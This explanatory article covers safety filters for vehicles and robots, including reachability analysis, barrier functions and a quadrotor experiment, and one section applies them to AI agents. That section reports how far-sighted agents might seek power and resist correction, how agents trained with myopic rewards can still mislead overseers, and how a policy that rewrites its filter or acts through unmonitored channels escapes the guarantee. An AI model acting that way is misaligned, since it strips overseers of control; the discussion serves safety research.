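# Safety filters and shields in control and robotics, and what they show for AI agents

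## What a safety filter is and why it bears on AI agents

A safety filter checks each action a controller proposes at run time and changes any action that would make a later failure unavoidable. Control engineers build these filters for aircraft, cars and robots whose main controllers are too complicated to verify in advance. The main controller pursues the task, and the filter's only job is to keep failure avoidable. This separation of roles has attracted researchers who work on the safety of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking their own actions.

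A safety filter has to look further ahead than the next moment. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a wall, with no room to steer, and can brake at 5 m/s² at most. A vehicle at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which here is 40 m. If the car is still going 20 m/s when it is 39 m from the wall, it hasn't hit anything or broken any rule, but it can no longer avoid a crash. Full braking from that point still brings it into the wall at about 3 m/s, and gentler braking makes the impact worse.

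### Failure sets, safe sets and horizons

The *state* of a system is a set of variables sufficient to predict its behaviour, in this case the car's distance d from the wall and its speed v. An *action* is whatever the controller can set at each moment, here the acceleration. The *failure set* contains the states the system must never enter, which are those where the front of the car is past the face of the wall. A *safe set* contains only states from which some policy (a rule that picks an action for each state) can avoid failure for ever, so it leaves out some states that are not yet failures. For the car, the largest such set, the *maximal safe set*, contains every state with d ≥ v²/10. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, derive the same parabola for a vehicle with one unit of thrust. All remaining states form the *backward reachable tube*,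 from which the controller can no longer prevent failure. The car at 39 m and 20 m/s is in the tube, because v²/10 is 40 m.

A controller's *horizon* is how far ahead it plans or predicts. Suppose the car's controller predicts one second ahead and brakes when it predicts a collision. At 20 m/s, it first predicts one when the car is 20 m from the wall, brakes as hard as it can, and hits the wall at 14 m/s. A longer horizon would let this car stop in time. But Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter*, their review of the field, that a robot's mission usually lasts longer than any horizon it can plan over. No machine can check an infinite sequence of future steps one by one.

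From every state in the safe set, at least one action leads to another state in the set, a property that control theorists call controlled invariance. Checking only the next step each time is therefore enough to keep the system safe indefinitely, because a system that is still in the set after this step will have a safe action available at the following one, and so on. The set's boundary already accounts for long-term consequences, and engineers can often compute it beforehand with a recursion that runs backwards from the failure set.

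### Monitor, fallback policy and intervention rule

The *task policy*, or nominal controller, proposes actions, and the safety filter checks them. Every safety filter has three parts. The *fallback policy* is a controller designed only to avoid failure; for the car, it is full braking. The *monitor* tests whether the fallback policy could still prevent failure after the proposed action. The *intervention rule* determines what happens to an action that fails the test.

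Suppose the car's filter runs ten times a second. The car is 43 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and the task policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². The monitor computes that one step later the car would be 40.99 m from the wall at 20.2 m/s and could stop in 40.80 m. The proposal narrowly passes and goes to the engine unchanged. A tenth of a second later, the task policy proposes the same acceleration again. The monitor now computes a distance of 38.96 m and a stopping distance of 41.62 m. Accelerating for another step would leave the car unable to stop before the wall, so the proposal fails. The intervention rule discards it and applies the brakes, and one step later the car is 39.00 m from the wall with a stopping distance of 38.81 m.

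The fallback was certain to work at that second step because the monitor had verified it at the first. Hsu and colleagues generalize this into a theorem. If the fallback policy can keep the system safe from the starting state, and the filter allows only actions after which the fallback can still do so, then the system stays out of the failure set under any task policy, even a neural network that nobody understands or a bad driver. The filter must keep the fallback available but might never need to use it.

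A filter that holds the car at rest forever satisfies the theorem but is useless. Hsu and colleagues note that customers might return such a robot, and they mention prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway. Designers would like a *least-restrictive filter*, defined by two conditions. Let S(x) be the set of actions that keep the next state inside the maximal safe set when the system is in state x.

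- The filter's output always belongs to S(x), wherever S(x) contains anything at all.
- A proposed action that already belongs to S(x) passes through unchanged.

The first condition gives safety, and the second prevents needless interference. Neither depends on the task, so one team can design the filter without knowing what the vehicle is for. Under suitable assumptions, this separation does not reduce the attainable task performance. The first condition needs its proviso because S(x) can be empty, as it is at 39 m and 20 m/s, where even a perfect filter has no safe action to substitute. The filter's guarantee therefore covers only systems that start inside the safe set.

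For most real robots, nobody can compute the maximal safe set, so working filters use a smaller safe set or an approximate one. A smaller set makes the filter step in earlier and more often than it needs to. An approximation may include unsafe states, which is worse because the filter may then step in too late.

### What a guarantee covers

The example so far has assumed perfect brakes and a perfectly known road. Real systems face *disturbances*, such as wind, worn parts, other drivers' behaviour and errors in the model. A *robust* guarantee holds for every disturbance within a stated bound. If the road can limit the car's braking to anything between 4 and 5 m/s², a robust filter must assume 4 and keep 50 m of room at 20 m/s. That guarantee does not cover ice that allows only 1 m/s², where the car would need 200 m to stop.

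A *probabilistic* guarantee instead assumes a distribution over disturbances and sets a minimum probability that the system will avoid failure. Rare failures are possible even when every assumption is correct. The stated probability may apply to the whole run or to each step, and per-step risk accumulates. If a filter permits a one-in-a-million chance of failure per step and runs ten steps a second, the probability of failure over an hour's 36,000 steps is about 3.5%, assuming the steps are independent. For comparison, commercial aviation reserves the label "extremely improbable" for failures on the order of one in a billion flight hours, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

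Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner but are wary of them for cars, since fatal road events tend to be unusual ones that a statistical assessment gives little weight. That seems right, but the robust alternative also has a weakness, because somebody must choose the bound. Real conditions may exceed a bound that is too narrow, and the machine will hardly move if the bound is too wide.

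Both kinds of guarantee are conditional, and engineers record the conditions in an *operational design domain*, the stated circumstances in which a system's guarantee is supposed to hold. For the car, these might be a dry road, working brakes and a wall that does not move. Hsu and colleagues explain that a guarantee only names the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failure. This is a fair reply to critics who sometimes object that guarantees promise an impossible absolute safety, and the question then becomes whether the conditions can be written down and checked. For a system that talks to people, the domain must include assumptions about what those people will do. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) expresses these assumptions as a set of actions that the person might take in each situation. The widest possible set contains everything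 a human could do, but a designer may narrow it, for instance by leaving out harm that people do knowingly.

### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s on games in which a pursuer chases an evader. He showed that the question of whether the evader is caught can be recast as how close the pursuer can get when both sides play as well as possible. Safety analysis uses the same game, with the controller as the evader and the worst possible disturbance as the pursuer. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that must stay within limits, contributed the maximal safe set, which it calls the "viability kernel". Aerospace engineers arrived at a similar architecture, which they call run-time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness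 in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A ground-collision system that the US Air Force had fielded less than two years earlier rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In this case, the pilot was the task policy. More recently, researchers have put filters around machine-learning systems so that a robot can learn by trial and error without wrecking itself. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, still lists monitoring and recovery among the main safety mechanisms, along with constraints and human takeover.

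### The question for AI agents

Short-sighted AI agents are of interest because far-sighted ones may seek power. Money, computing resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any distant goal, so an agent that plans far ahead may have reason to accumulate them and to resist correction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, lists an adequate time horizon among the prerequisites for such behaviour. The agent has to care about outcomes distant enough that it could gain power and then use it. An agent that must finish a coding task within ten minutes may not have time to break into extra computers, even if they would help. A footnote in Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), adds that short-sighted agents seem more likely to give up a kind of power once they have finished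 using it.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges arguments that infer that agents would pursue power from the claim that power would help agents with many different goals. If that challenge succeeds, a short horizon removes a smaller danger than its advocates suppose. A short task also doesn't ensure that the agent has a short horizon. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are brief, but he also mentions a longer one, helping a company grow over five years, and he warns that training could unintentionally leave an agent caring about outcomes with no time limit.

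Short horizons are also dangerous because the agent may disregard harm that comes after its horizon ends. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small model. An AI assistant gains or loses points according to a user's satisfaction, and the conversation stops if its total reaches zero. It has 10 points and one round left. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of pleasing the user and gaining 10 points, but otherwise loses 20. An extreme answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 points, but otherwise loses 100. Counting the full losses, the moderate answer is worth 7 points on average and the extreme answer 4.5. But the assistant can lose only the 10 points it has, which changes the averages to 8 and 9, so it gives the extreme answer. The user bears the rest of the loss. The example shows that an agent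 can be reckless without malice when its calculation omits part of the loss, but the agent is idealised, and the example doesn't show how often deployed systems behave this way.

One response is to supply foresight during training. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) reward an agent only for its immediate step, and include in that reward an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. They prove that, in their model of the training incentives, such an agent has no incentive to control later states, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) gives an incentive to control all of them. An agent trained with MONA can still gain by misleading the overseer, and it forgoes good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Agents made to ignore part of their future can lose a lot of reward this way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives an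 example from a different scheme, which trains agents to be neutral about how long they run. In simple grid worlds, the reward these agents pass up can be made arbitrarily large.

A safety filter would supply the foresight at run time without changing the short-sighted task policy. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child who asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. "Put it in a bowl" is a harmless sentence, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that could foresee this would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Bajcsy and Fisac apply the fallback policy, monitor and intervention rule to such conversations with almost no change in the mathematics, and *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) does the same for AI agents.

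The mathematics of safety filters is easier to carry over to AI agents than the premises it depends on. First, someone must define failure in terms the system can detect from the information it has. Second, there must be a fallback. A car can stop, but stopping an agent halfway through a bank transfer may itself cause harm, and an agent that refuses to speak does not help a child who has already switched on the microwave. Third, every consequential action must go through the filter. The theorem covers both hostile and clumsy task policies, but it does not cover a policy that can rewrite the filter or act through a channel the filter does not monitor.

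The monitor must also look far enough ahead, which is easy to get wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes cautious upper estimates of the probability that an action causes harm. In one worked example, this is the probability that the next state is harmful. Applied to the car, such a test would allow it to accelerate at 41 m, because the next state contains no collision. The test would work only if "harmful" already included every state in the backward reachable tube, and finding those states takes most of the effort.

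Finally, if the monitor for an AI agent is itself a powerful AI system, it should be able to foresee harm without having goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests using a non-agentic predictor that estimates the harm a proposed action would do, including in the long term, and can block the action. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the safety argument for this approach in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor learns to explain a fixed body of data, and its training never rewards it for the effects its predictions have on the world. When the predicted harm of an action exceeds a threshold, the system withholds its output and can hand over to a safe fallback. They argue that this training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides harm, assuming, among other things, that such predictors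 are rare to begin with. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

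## Computing the largest safe set: Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

For the braking car, the maximal safe set follows from a formula for stopping distance. Most machines have no such formula, because they can turn as well as brake and are affected by wind or other traffic. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general numerical method for computing the set. It works backwards from the failure set, using a model of how the machine moves, and also yields the best possible fallback policy.

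### Avoidance as a game

The method treats a disturbance, such as wind, as the pursuer in Isaacs's game. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that this imaginary opponent represents the worst gust that could occur during a manoeuvre. A controller that can withstand that gust can also withstand any other that could occur.

Isaacs came to these games through the problem of steering a missile to catch an aircraft. In a recollection quoted in MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, he describes early discussions at RAND in which people proposed steering rules for the missile, then discarded them because the aircraft could respond in ways that defeated them. A good rule for the missile has to allow for the aircraft's best reply, which in turn depends on the missile's rule. Isaacs called this kind of contest a *differential game* and examined its definition in the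 RAND memorandum *Differential Games II* (1954).

Isaacs called the yes-or-no question of capture a "game of kind" and reformulated it as a "game of degree" about the closest distance. Hsu and colleagues note that the best strategies in the distance game are also best in the original one. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, the distance distinguishes a narrow escape from a comfortable one, and it changes gradually from state to state. A computer can therefore estimate it between the points of a grid and work out which action would increase it.

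Safety analysis replaces the distance between the players with a *margin function* g, which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. Its size is usually the distance to the set's edge. For the car, g is the distance d to the wall. For two aircraft, it could be their separation minus the five miles that US rules require. The *safety value function* V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have, starting from state x, under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. The states where V(x) is zero or more make up the maximal safe set, and the rest make up the backward reachable tube.

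### The recursion

This definition covers an infinite future, but V also satisfies an equation that looks only one step ahead:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

Here u is the action, w is the disturbance (the letter d already stands for the car's distance), and f(x, u, w) is the next state according to the model. The equation is easiest to read from the inside out:

- V(f(x, u, w)) is the smallest margin from the next state onwards.
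- "Min over w" selects the disturbance that makes this margin as small as possible, once the controller has chosen u.
- "Max over u" selects the action whose worst outcome is the least bad.
- The outer "min" compares that outcome with the present margin g(x) and keeps the smaller of the two.

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a similar equation with a sum in place of the outer minimum. The value of a state is the current reward plus the value of the next state, usually with later rewards discounted. Suppose a car's reward at each of ten moments is its distance from a wall in metres. One car stays 5 m away throughout, for a total of 50. Another stays 30 m away for nine moments, but at the tenth it has crashed 1 m past the face of the wall, which counts as −1. Its total is 269, so the sum favours the car that crashed. The safety value function uses only the lowest reward, which is 5 for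 the first car and −1 for the second. A designer who prefers sums can add a penalty for crashing, but must then decide how large to make it, and enough reward elsewhere can still outweigh it.

### The braking car, worked backwards

A car braking at a from speed v stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a). No other action would leave it further from the wall at any later moment, which makes full braking the best avoidance policy. The smallest future margin is whatever distance remains when the car has stopped:

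V(d, v) = d − v²/(2a)

This is zero at d = v²/(2a), which is the boundary of the safe set.

A computer can find the same boundary without the formula. This example uses one-second steps, speeds of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s, and two possible actions, coasting and braking at 5 m/s². Braking for one step reduces the speed by 5 m/s and moves the car forward by v − 2.5 metres, or 17.5 m from a starting speed of 20 m/s. The computer first sets V equal to g everywhere, so every car not yet in the wall counts as safe. It then applies the recursion at every grid point, repeating until the values stop changing. The middle columns of the table give the smallest distance that counts as safe at each speed, and the last column follows a single state.

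| Backward steps | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 15 m/s | 20 m/s | V at 35 m and 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 35 |
| 1 | 2.5 m | 7.5 m | 12.5 m | 17.5 m | 17.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 m | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m | 5 |
| 3 | 2.5 m | 10 m | 22.5 m | 37.5 m | −2.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 m | 10 m | 22.5 m | 40 m | −5 |

A fifth step changes nothing, and the last row agrees with v²/10 at every speed. Each backward step covers one more second of the future. After two steps, the car at 35 m still has a positive value, because full braking would keep it out of the wall for two seconds. The third step shows that it would crash even with full braking. Once the values stop changing, they hold for any length of time, even though each step compares only neighbouring moments.

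On the uncertain road, where braking may be anything from 4 to 5 m/s², the inner minimum is always at 4. V becomes d − v²/8, which moves the boundary at 20 m/s from 40 m to the 50 m given earlier. For a car 45 m from the wall at that speed, the uncertainty alone lowers V from 5 to −5. If braking turns out to be 5 m/s², the car can still stop with 5 m to spare, but the filter can no longer guarantee that it will stop in time.

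Learning algorithms, which estimate V from experience, cannot use the recursion quite as it stands, because it has false solutions. If no state has a margin below −100 m, then setting V to −100 everywhere also satisfies the equation. The backward computation avoids this by starting from V = g, but a learner that starts from an arbitrary guess has no such protection. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, describes a remedy that Fisac and co-authors introduced, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Leaving out the disturbance, it is:

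V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

Repeated updates now converge on a single solution, which approaches the true one as γ approaches 1. A smaller γ can make an unsafe state appear safe. For the car at 35 m and 20 m/s on the good road, the true value is −5. Setting γ = 0.99 gives about −4.3, but γ = 0.9 gives about +2, which wrongly classifies the car as safe. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that some discounted versions change the meaning of the original problem, and proposes an update designed to leave the boundary unchanged.

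### From the value function to the filter

With V stored in a table, the filter needs very little else. Its monitor looks up the value of the state that the proposed action would lead to, under the worst disturbance. Its fallback policy, π*, is the action with the best worst-case value:

π*(x) = the u that maximises [ min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) ]

The switching filter combines the two:

- If min over w of V(f(x, u_task, w)) ≥ 0, apply the task policy's action u_task.
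- Otherwise, apply π*(x).

Suppose this filter runs ten times a second on the uncertain road. The car is 52 m from the wall at 20 m/s, so its value is 2, and the task policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². One step later the car would be at 49.99 m and 20.2 m/s, with a value of −1.02, so the filter brakes instead. If the road allows braking at only 4 m/s², the value stays at 2. If it allows 5, the value rises to about 2.5, because conditions were better than the worst case and the car gained some room. The filter looks up these values in the table, so it never has to simulate the stop.

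### The continuous-time equation

Vehicles move continuously, so engineers usually state the problem as a differential equation. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that the region where the solution is zero or less is exactly the set of states from which the opponent can force a failure within a given time. In the notation used here, the equation is:

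∂V/∂t + min{ 0, H } = 0, with H = max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w)

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, and the gradient ∇V measures how much V changes with each state variable. Their product is the rate at which V changes as the system moves, and H is that rate when both sides play their best. The computation starts at time zero with V = g and runs backwards. The minimum with zero means that V cannot rise as the time horizon gets longer, so a later recovery cannot cancel an earlier failure. In the lecture slides *Decision-Making & Control for Safe Interactive Autonomy*, Leung (2024) describes this as taking the minimum value along the trajectory.

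We can check this for the car on the good road. At 20 m/s, V falls by 1 m for each metre of distance lost and by 4 m for each extra metre per second of speed. If the car coasts, V therefore falls by 20 m every second. If it brakes at 5 m/s², the lost distance still lowers V by 20 m every second, but the drop in speed raises it by 5 × 4 = 20 m. H is therefore zero, so V has stopped changing and the computation is complete.

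The minimum with zero comes from letting the opponent freeze the motion at any point. Without freezing, the game would check only whether the system is in the failure set at the final moment, so an aircraft that flew into another's protected zone and out the far side before time ran out would count as having avoided a collision. Mitchell and colleagues added freezing to rule this out, and they showed that the resulting game leads to the equation above.

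They also let the opponent react instantly to the controller's current action, though not to its future ones. This advantage can make the unsafe set too large but never too small, so any error is on the side of safety. The analysis can be overly pessimistic, however, because even if an unknown quantity is really constant, such as an aircraft's weight, it treats that quantity as if it could change from moment to moment.

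Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on two aircraft flying level at fixed speeds, each able to turn at a limited rate. The model has three variables, two for relative position and one for relative heading. The unsafe region extends for miles in front of an aircraft but hardly at all behind it. This problem has a known exact solution, so they compared their computed boundary with about 240,000 exact points and found an average error of less than 3% of the spacing between grid points. They then applied precomputed regions to about 1,600 cases from the air traffic centre responsible for northern California and Nevada. The method found every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. One of the conflicts it flagged was between an aircraft from Anchorage and another from Philadelphia, which the human controller had resolved by ordering one of them down to 24,000 feet.

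That is a good result, but the test used recorded flights, so it covered detecting conflicts, not steering out of them. The theorem describes the exact solution, but a computer only approximates it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the error may go in either direction, so an engineer has to add a margin to keep the guarantee. The amount of computation also rises exponentially with the number of state variables, which is why the examples are small.

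### A quadrotor that learns to fly

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) put such a filter on a real quadrotor, a small four-rotor helicopter, while it learned to fly (*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*). The safety analysis used only two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, and a separate onboard controller kept the vehicle level. The failure set was everything below the floor or above a ceiling at 2.8 m. To allow for forces missing from the model, the team assumed a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. They computed V and the fallback policy in advance and stored both as tables. The filter let the learning controller fly the vehicle while V was positive and switched to the fallback when V reached zero.

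The learning controller had to follow a target that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m above the floor. It computed the thrust as a weighted combination of quantities such as the altitude error, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights during flight. All the weights started at zero, so the quadrotor fell at first. When it reached the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust, and the vehicle slowed and hovered just above the floor.

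At first the two controllers alternated rapidly near the edge of the safe set. The interventions slowed the learning, because the system learned little about how well the learning controller worked while the fallback policy was flying. After about 40 seconds the learning controller began to climb towards its target. By 60 seconds it was roughly following the target, and the filter intervened only during steep descents. The quadrotor never crashed. This supports the claim that a filter can protect a system from a task policy with no competence, at least when the model is accurate enough.

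In another flight, Fisac and colleagues let the system replace the cautious bound with one estimated from its own measurements. After ten seconds of flight, it computed a new bound and a new safe set, but it had too little data and the set was too large. As a second safeguard, the system continually estimated the probability that the disturbance at its current state lay within the assumed bound. When that probability fell too low, the fallback took over even where V was positive. This kept the quadrotor away from the floor until a better estimate, based on 20 seconds of data, allowed it to descend again. The final safe set was larger than the original one.

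In the last experiment, the team deliberately made the model wrong by switching on a fan on the floor while a lighter quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path. The assumed disturbance was up to 2 m/s², and the fan's effect grew stronger as the vehicle came lower. With the ordinary filter alone, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly because the filter relied on thrust having an effect it no longer had. With the added check, the system detected the mismatch near the floor, and the fallback kept the vehicle out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

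Fisac and colleagues also explain why retreating early can work even when part of the model is wrong. Their theorem requires the disturbance bound to be correct only along one contour of V. Suppose oil covers the last 4 m before the wall, and the rest of the road allows at least 4 m/s² of braking. The contour V = 5 lies entirely on the good road, so a car that starts full braking there stops before it reaches the oil. A filter that waits until V = 0 may let the car drive onto the oil. However, nobody knows beforehand which contour will be reliable, and checking a whole contour in flight takes a lot of computation, so the quadrotor checked only its current state. This check gives a weaker, local guarantee, and Fisac and colleagues describe the method as a useful best effort where that guarantee doesn't apply.

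### What the method presupposes

The quadrotor experiments depended on four things that the method does not supply. The first was a known state. A motion-capture system in the laboratory measured the vehicle's position, so the filter could always find the right entry in the table. According to Hsu and colleagues, when a robot cannot observe its state directly, the analysis can instead use the information the robot has, such as the set of states it might be in. That information usually takes more variables to describe than the state does, which makes the computation harder.

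The method also needs a model of the dynamics. Fisac and colleagues obtained theirs by placing the quadrotor on a scale and measuring how much lighter it became at different thrust settings. This simple model was enough because the physics of vertical flight is well understood and the disturbance bound covered the remaining errors.

That bound is harder to choose for systems that share a space with people. Leung suggests using recorded driving to learn which actions people actually take, though the guarantee then applies only around drivers who behave like those in the recordings.

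Finally, someone has to write down the failure set. For the quadrotor, this took one line requiring the altitude to stay between 0 and 2.8 m. That constraint did not cover a person's hand resting on the floor, so the filter would have let the quadrotor descend onto it.

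## Limiting the approach to danger: control barrier functions

The switching filter's abrupt overrides can make a machine's motion erratic near the edge of the safe set, as Hsu and colleagues note and as the quadrotor's first flight showed. A filter built on a *control barrier function* intervenes more gradually. It limits how fast the system may approach the edge, and the limit tightens as the system gets closer.

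### The barrier condition

A control barrier function h gives each state a number that is zero or more inside a safe set and negative outside it. At every state in the set, at least one available action must satisfy

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. The designer chooses α, which must increase with h and equal zero when h is zero. A common choice is a constant times h. Far from the edge, α(h) is large and h may fall quickly. At the edge, α(h) is zero and h may not fall at all.

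To become negative, h would have to fall through zero, and the condition forbids it from falling there. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace this reasoning to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. It states that, for a suitably smooth system, trajectories stay in the set exactly when h is not decreasing anywhere on its boundary. With α(h) = kh, the condition also gives a lower bound for every later time t:

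h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−kt)

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

Some earlier versions of the idea required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set, which is much stricter. A car 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s has 20 m to spare, but under that rule it could never use any of that margin, so it would have to brake fully at once.

The condition also applies just outside the set, where α(h) is negative, so h must rise and the filter steers the system back. Ames and colleagues consider this useful in practice because noise and modelling errors may push a system slightly outside the set. This helps a car that has drifted across a lane marking, but not one that is too close to the wall to stop, because even full braking cannot make its h rise.

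### The nearest permitted action

For many machines, the action enters the equations of motion in a simple way:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f(x) is the part of the motion that happens whatever the controller does, and g(x)u is the part proportional to the action u. The barrier condition is then a linear inequality in u, and the filter can choose its output by solving a small optimisation problem called a *quadratic program*:

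minimise ½‖u − u_task‖² over u, subject to ∇h · f(x) + ∇h · g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The solution is the permitted action nearest to the one the task policy proposed. If the proposal already satisfies the inequality, it passes through unchanged. Computers can solve such programs quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, mention related controllers that ran between 200 and 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars. However, a robot that keeps choosing the nearest permitted action can get stuck behind an obstacle.

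For the braking car, take h = d − v²/(2a) with a = 5 m/s², which is the distance left over after a full stop. Let u be the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes. Then

ḣ = −v − (v/5)u

The first term is the distance the car is losing, and the second is the change in its stopping distance. Putting this into the barrier condition gives a limit on u:

u ≤ 5(α(h)/v − 1)

At 60 m and 20 m/s, h is 20. With α(h) = 0.5h, the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. With α(h) = h, it may hold its speed, and with α(h) = 2h, it may accelerate at up to 5 m/s². The safe set is the same in all three cases, and α only determines how early the filter starts to slow the car. A very steep α makes the filter behave much like the switching filter.

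### A continuous proof and a controller that acts in steps

The proof assumes that the filter solves its program at every instant. Suppose instead that the filter uses α(h) = 2h, updates twice a second, and lets the car accelerate at 5 m/s² until the next update. Half a second later, the car is 49.375 m from the wall at 22.5 m/s and needs 50.625 m to stop, so h is −1.25 and the car will hit the wall at about 3.5 m/s even with full braking.

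Under the continuous-time bound, h would still be at least 7.4 at that moment. A filter acting continuously would have reduced the permitted acceleration as h fell. With updates every tenth of a second, h would be about 6.5, slightly below the bound but well above zero. The switching filter would have rejected the acceleration even with half-second steps, because it checks the state at the end of the step, while the barrier condition checks only the rate of change at the start.

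One fix is for the barrier filter to check h at the end of the step as well. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) does this and adds a margin to cover what happens between updates. This makes the optimisation problem harder. For the car, h at the end of a step depends on u², so the constraint is no longer linear.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, keep the constraint linear and tighten it instead. If the filter acts every T seconds and ḣ can fall by at most η per second during a step, one of their conditions is

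ḣ ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½Tη

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. For the car, η is 10 and T is 0.5. Choosing γ = 1 gives the earlier rule, α(h) = 2h, plus a margin of 2.5. The filter now limits the acceleration to 4.375 m/s², and half a second later h is 0.22, so the car can still stop.

A larger margin restricts the system more, which can prevent it from completing its task. Breeden and colleagues simulated a wheeled vehicle avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation. Their methods completed both tasks in cases where an earlier method with a larger margin failed.

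Short steps do not always solve the problem. Suppose the car is stationary half a metre from the wall. Its stopping distance is zero and, for an instant, no action changes h, so the program permits full acceleration. If the next update comes half a second later, the car will already have hit the wall. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the filter becoming inactive. The paper simulates a system modelled from quadrotor data, with an oval safe set and updates every millisecond. The system still left the safe set after passing through states where the action had no immediate effect on h.

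Proposed remedies include favouring a known safe controller over the task policy near states where the filter is inactive, moving the safe set so that these states fall where the task policy is harmless, and replacing the oval with several flat boundaries on which the action always has an effect. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) also combines several barriers and derives a maximum time between updates.

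For some applications, a small violation is acceptable. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, fast enough sampling keeps the system inside a slightly enlarged version of the safe set. That may be enough if the designer has left a margin between the safe set and the real danger.

### When no permitted action exists

The tightened condition keeps the car safe for one step, but at the next update the filter's program has no solution. With h at 0.22, the condition requires h to rise, and full braking can only keep it constant. The car's brakes can satisfy the condition only when h is at least 1.25. The car can still stop if the filter defaults to full braking when its program has no solution.

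A poor choice of h can cause the same trouble even without sampling. In a 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues first design an adaptive cruise control, which automatically slows a car behind slower traffic. They use the rule that the gap d in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h. With the speed v in m/s, this gives h = d − 1.8v. In simulation, the filter maintained the gap, but only by exceeding typical comfort limits on acceleration, because the program placed no limit on the force at the wheels.

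That barrier lets a car travelling at 20 m/s get as close as 36 m to the wall. There the condition requires braking at 11.1 m/s², more than twice what the brakes can deliver, and even at full braking the car needs 40 m to stop. At 15 m/s and 27 m, the condition requires 8.3 m/s², which is also impossible, although this car could stop in 22.5 m. A program with no solution therefore points to a problem with h, but doesn't always mean that a crash is unavoidable.

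Ames and colleagues fixed their cruise control by deriving two new barriers that account for the limited braking force. The simpler one is cautious, while the more complicated one gives the maximal safe set if rolling resistance is ignored. They also put the driver's chosen speed into the quadratic program as a soft constraint, which the program may violate for a penalty. The controller therefore keeps the safe gap when it conflicts with the chosen speed.

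Adding more safety constraints can make the program infeasible again. For example, a car may be able to stop before the wall or stay ahead of a lorry close behind it, but not both.

### When the action takes effect only later

The distance to the wall, h = d, does not work directly as the barrier because its derivative, ḣ = −v, does not contain u. The brakes affect the distance only by changing the speed. Control theorists say that this h has *relative degree* two because u first appears in its second derivative.

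A *high-order barrier* applies the condition twice. The first application, with a constant k₁, limits the speed to v ≤ k₁d. The designer turns this limit into a second barrier, ψ = k₁d − v, and requires ψ̇ ≥ −k₂ψ. The action now appears:

u ≤ k₁k₂d − (k₁ + k₂)v

If the car starts with both d and ψ at zero or more and always obeys this rule, it never reaches the wall.

The brakes must still be strong enough to satisfy the rule, which requires braking at k₁v when ψ is zero. At 20 m/s with a braking limit of 5 m/s², k₁ can be at most 0.25, so the car must stay at least 80 m from the wall, twice its stopping distance. The method doesn't need a formula for stopping distance, but here it excludes much of the safe set.

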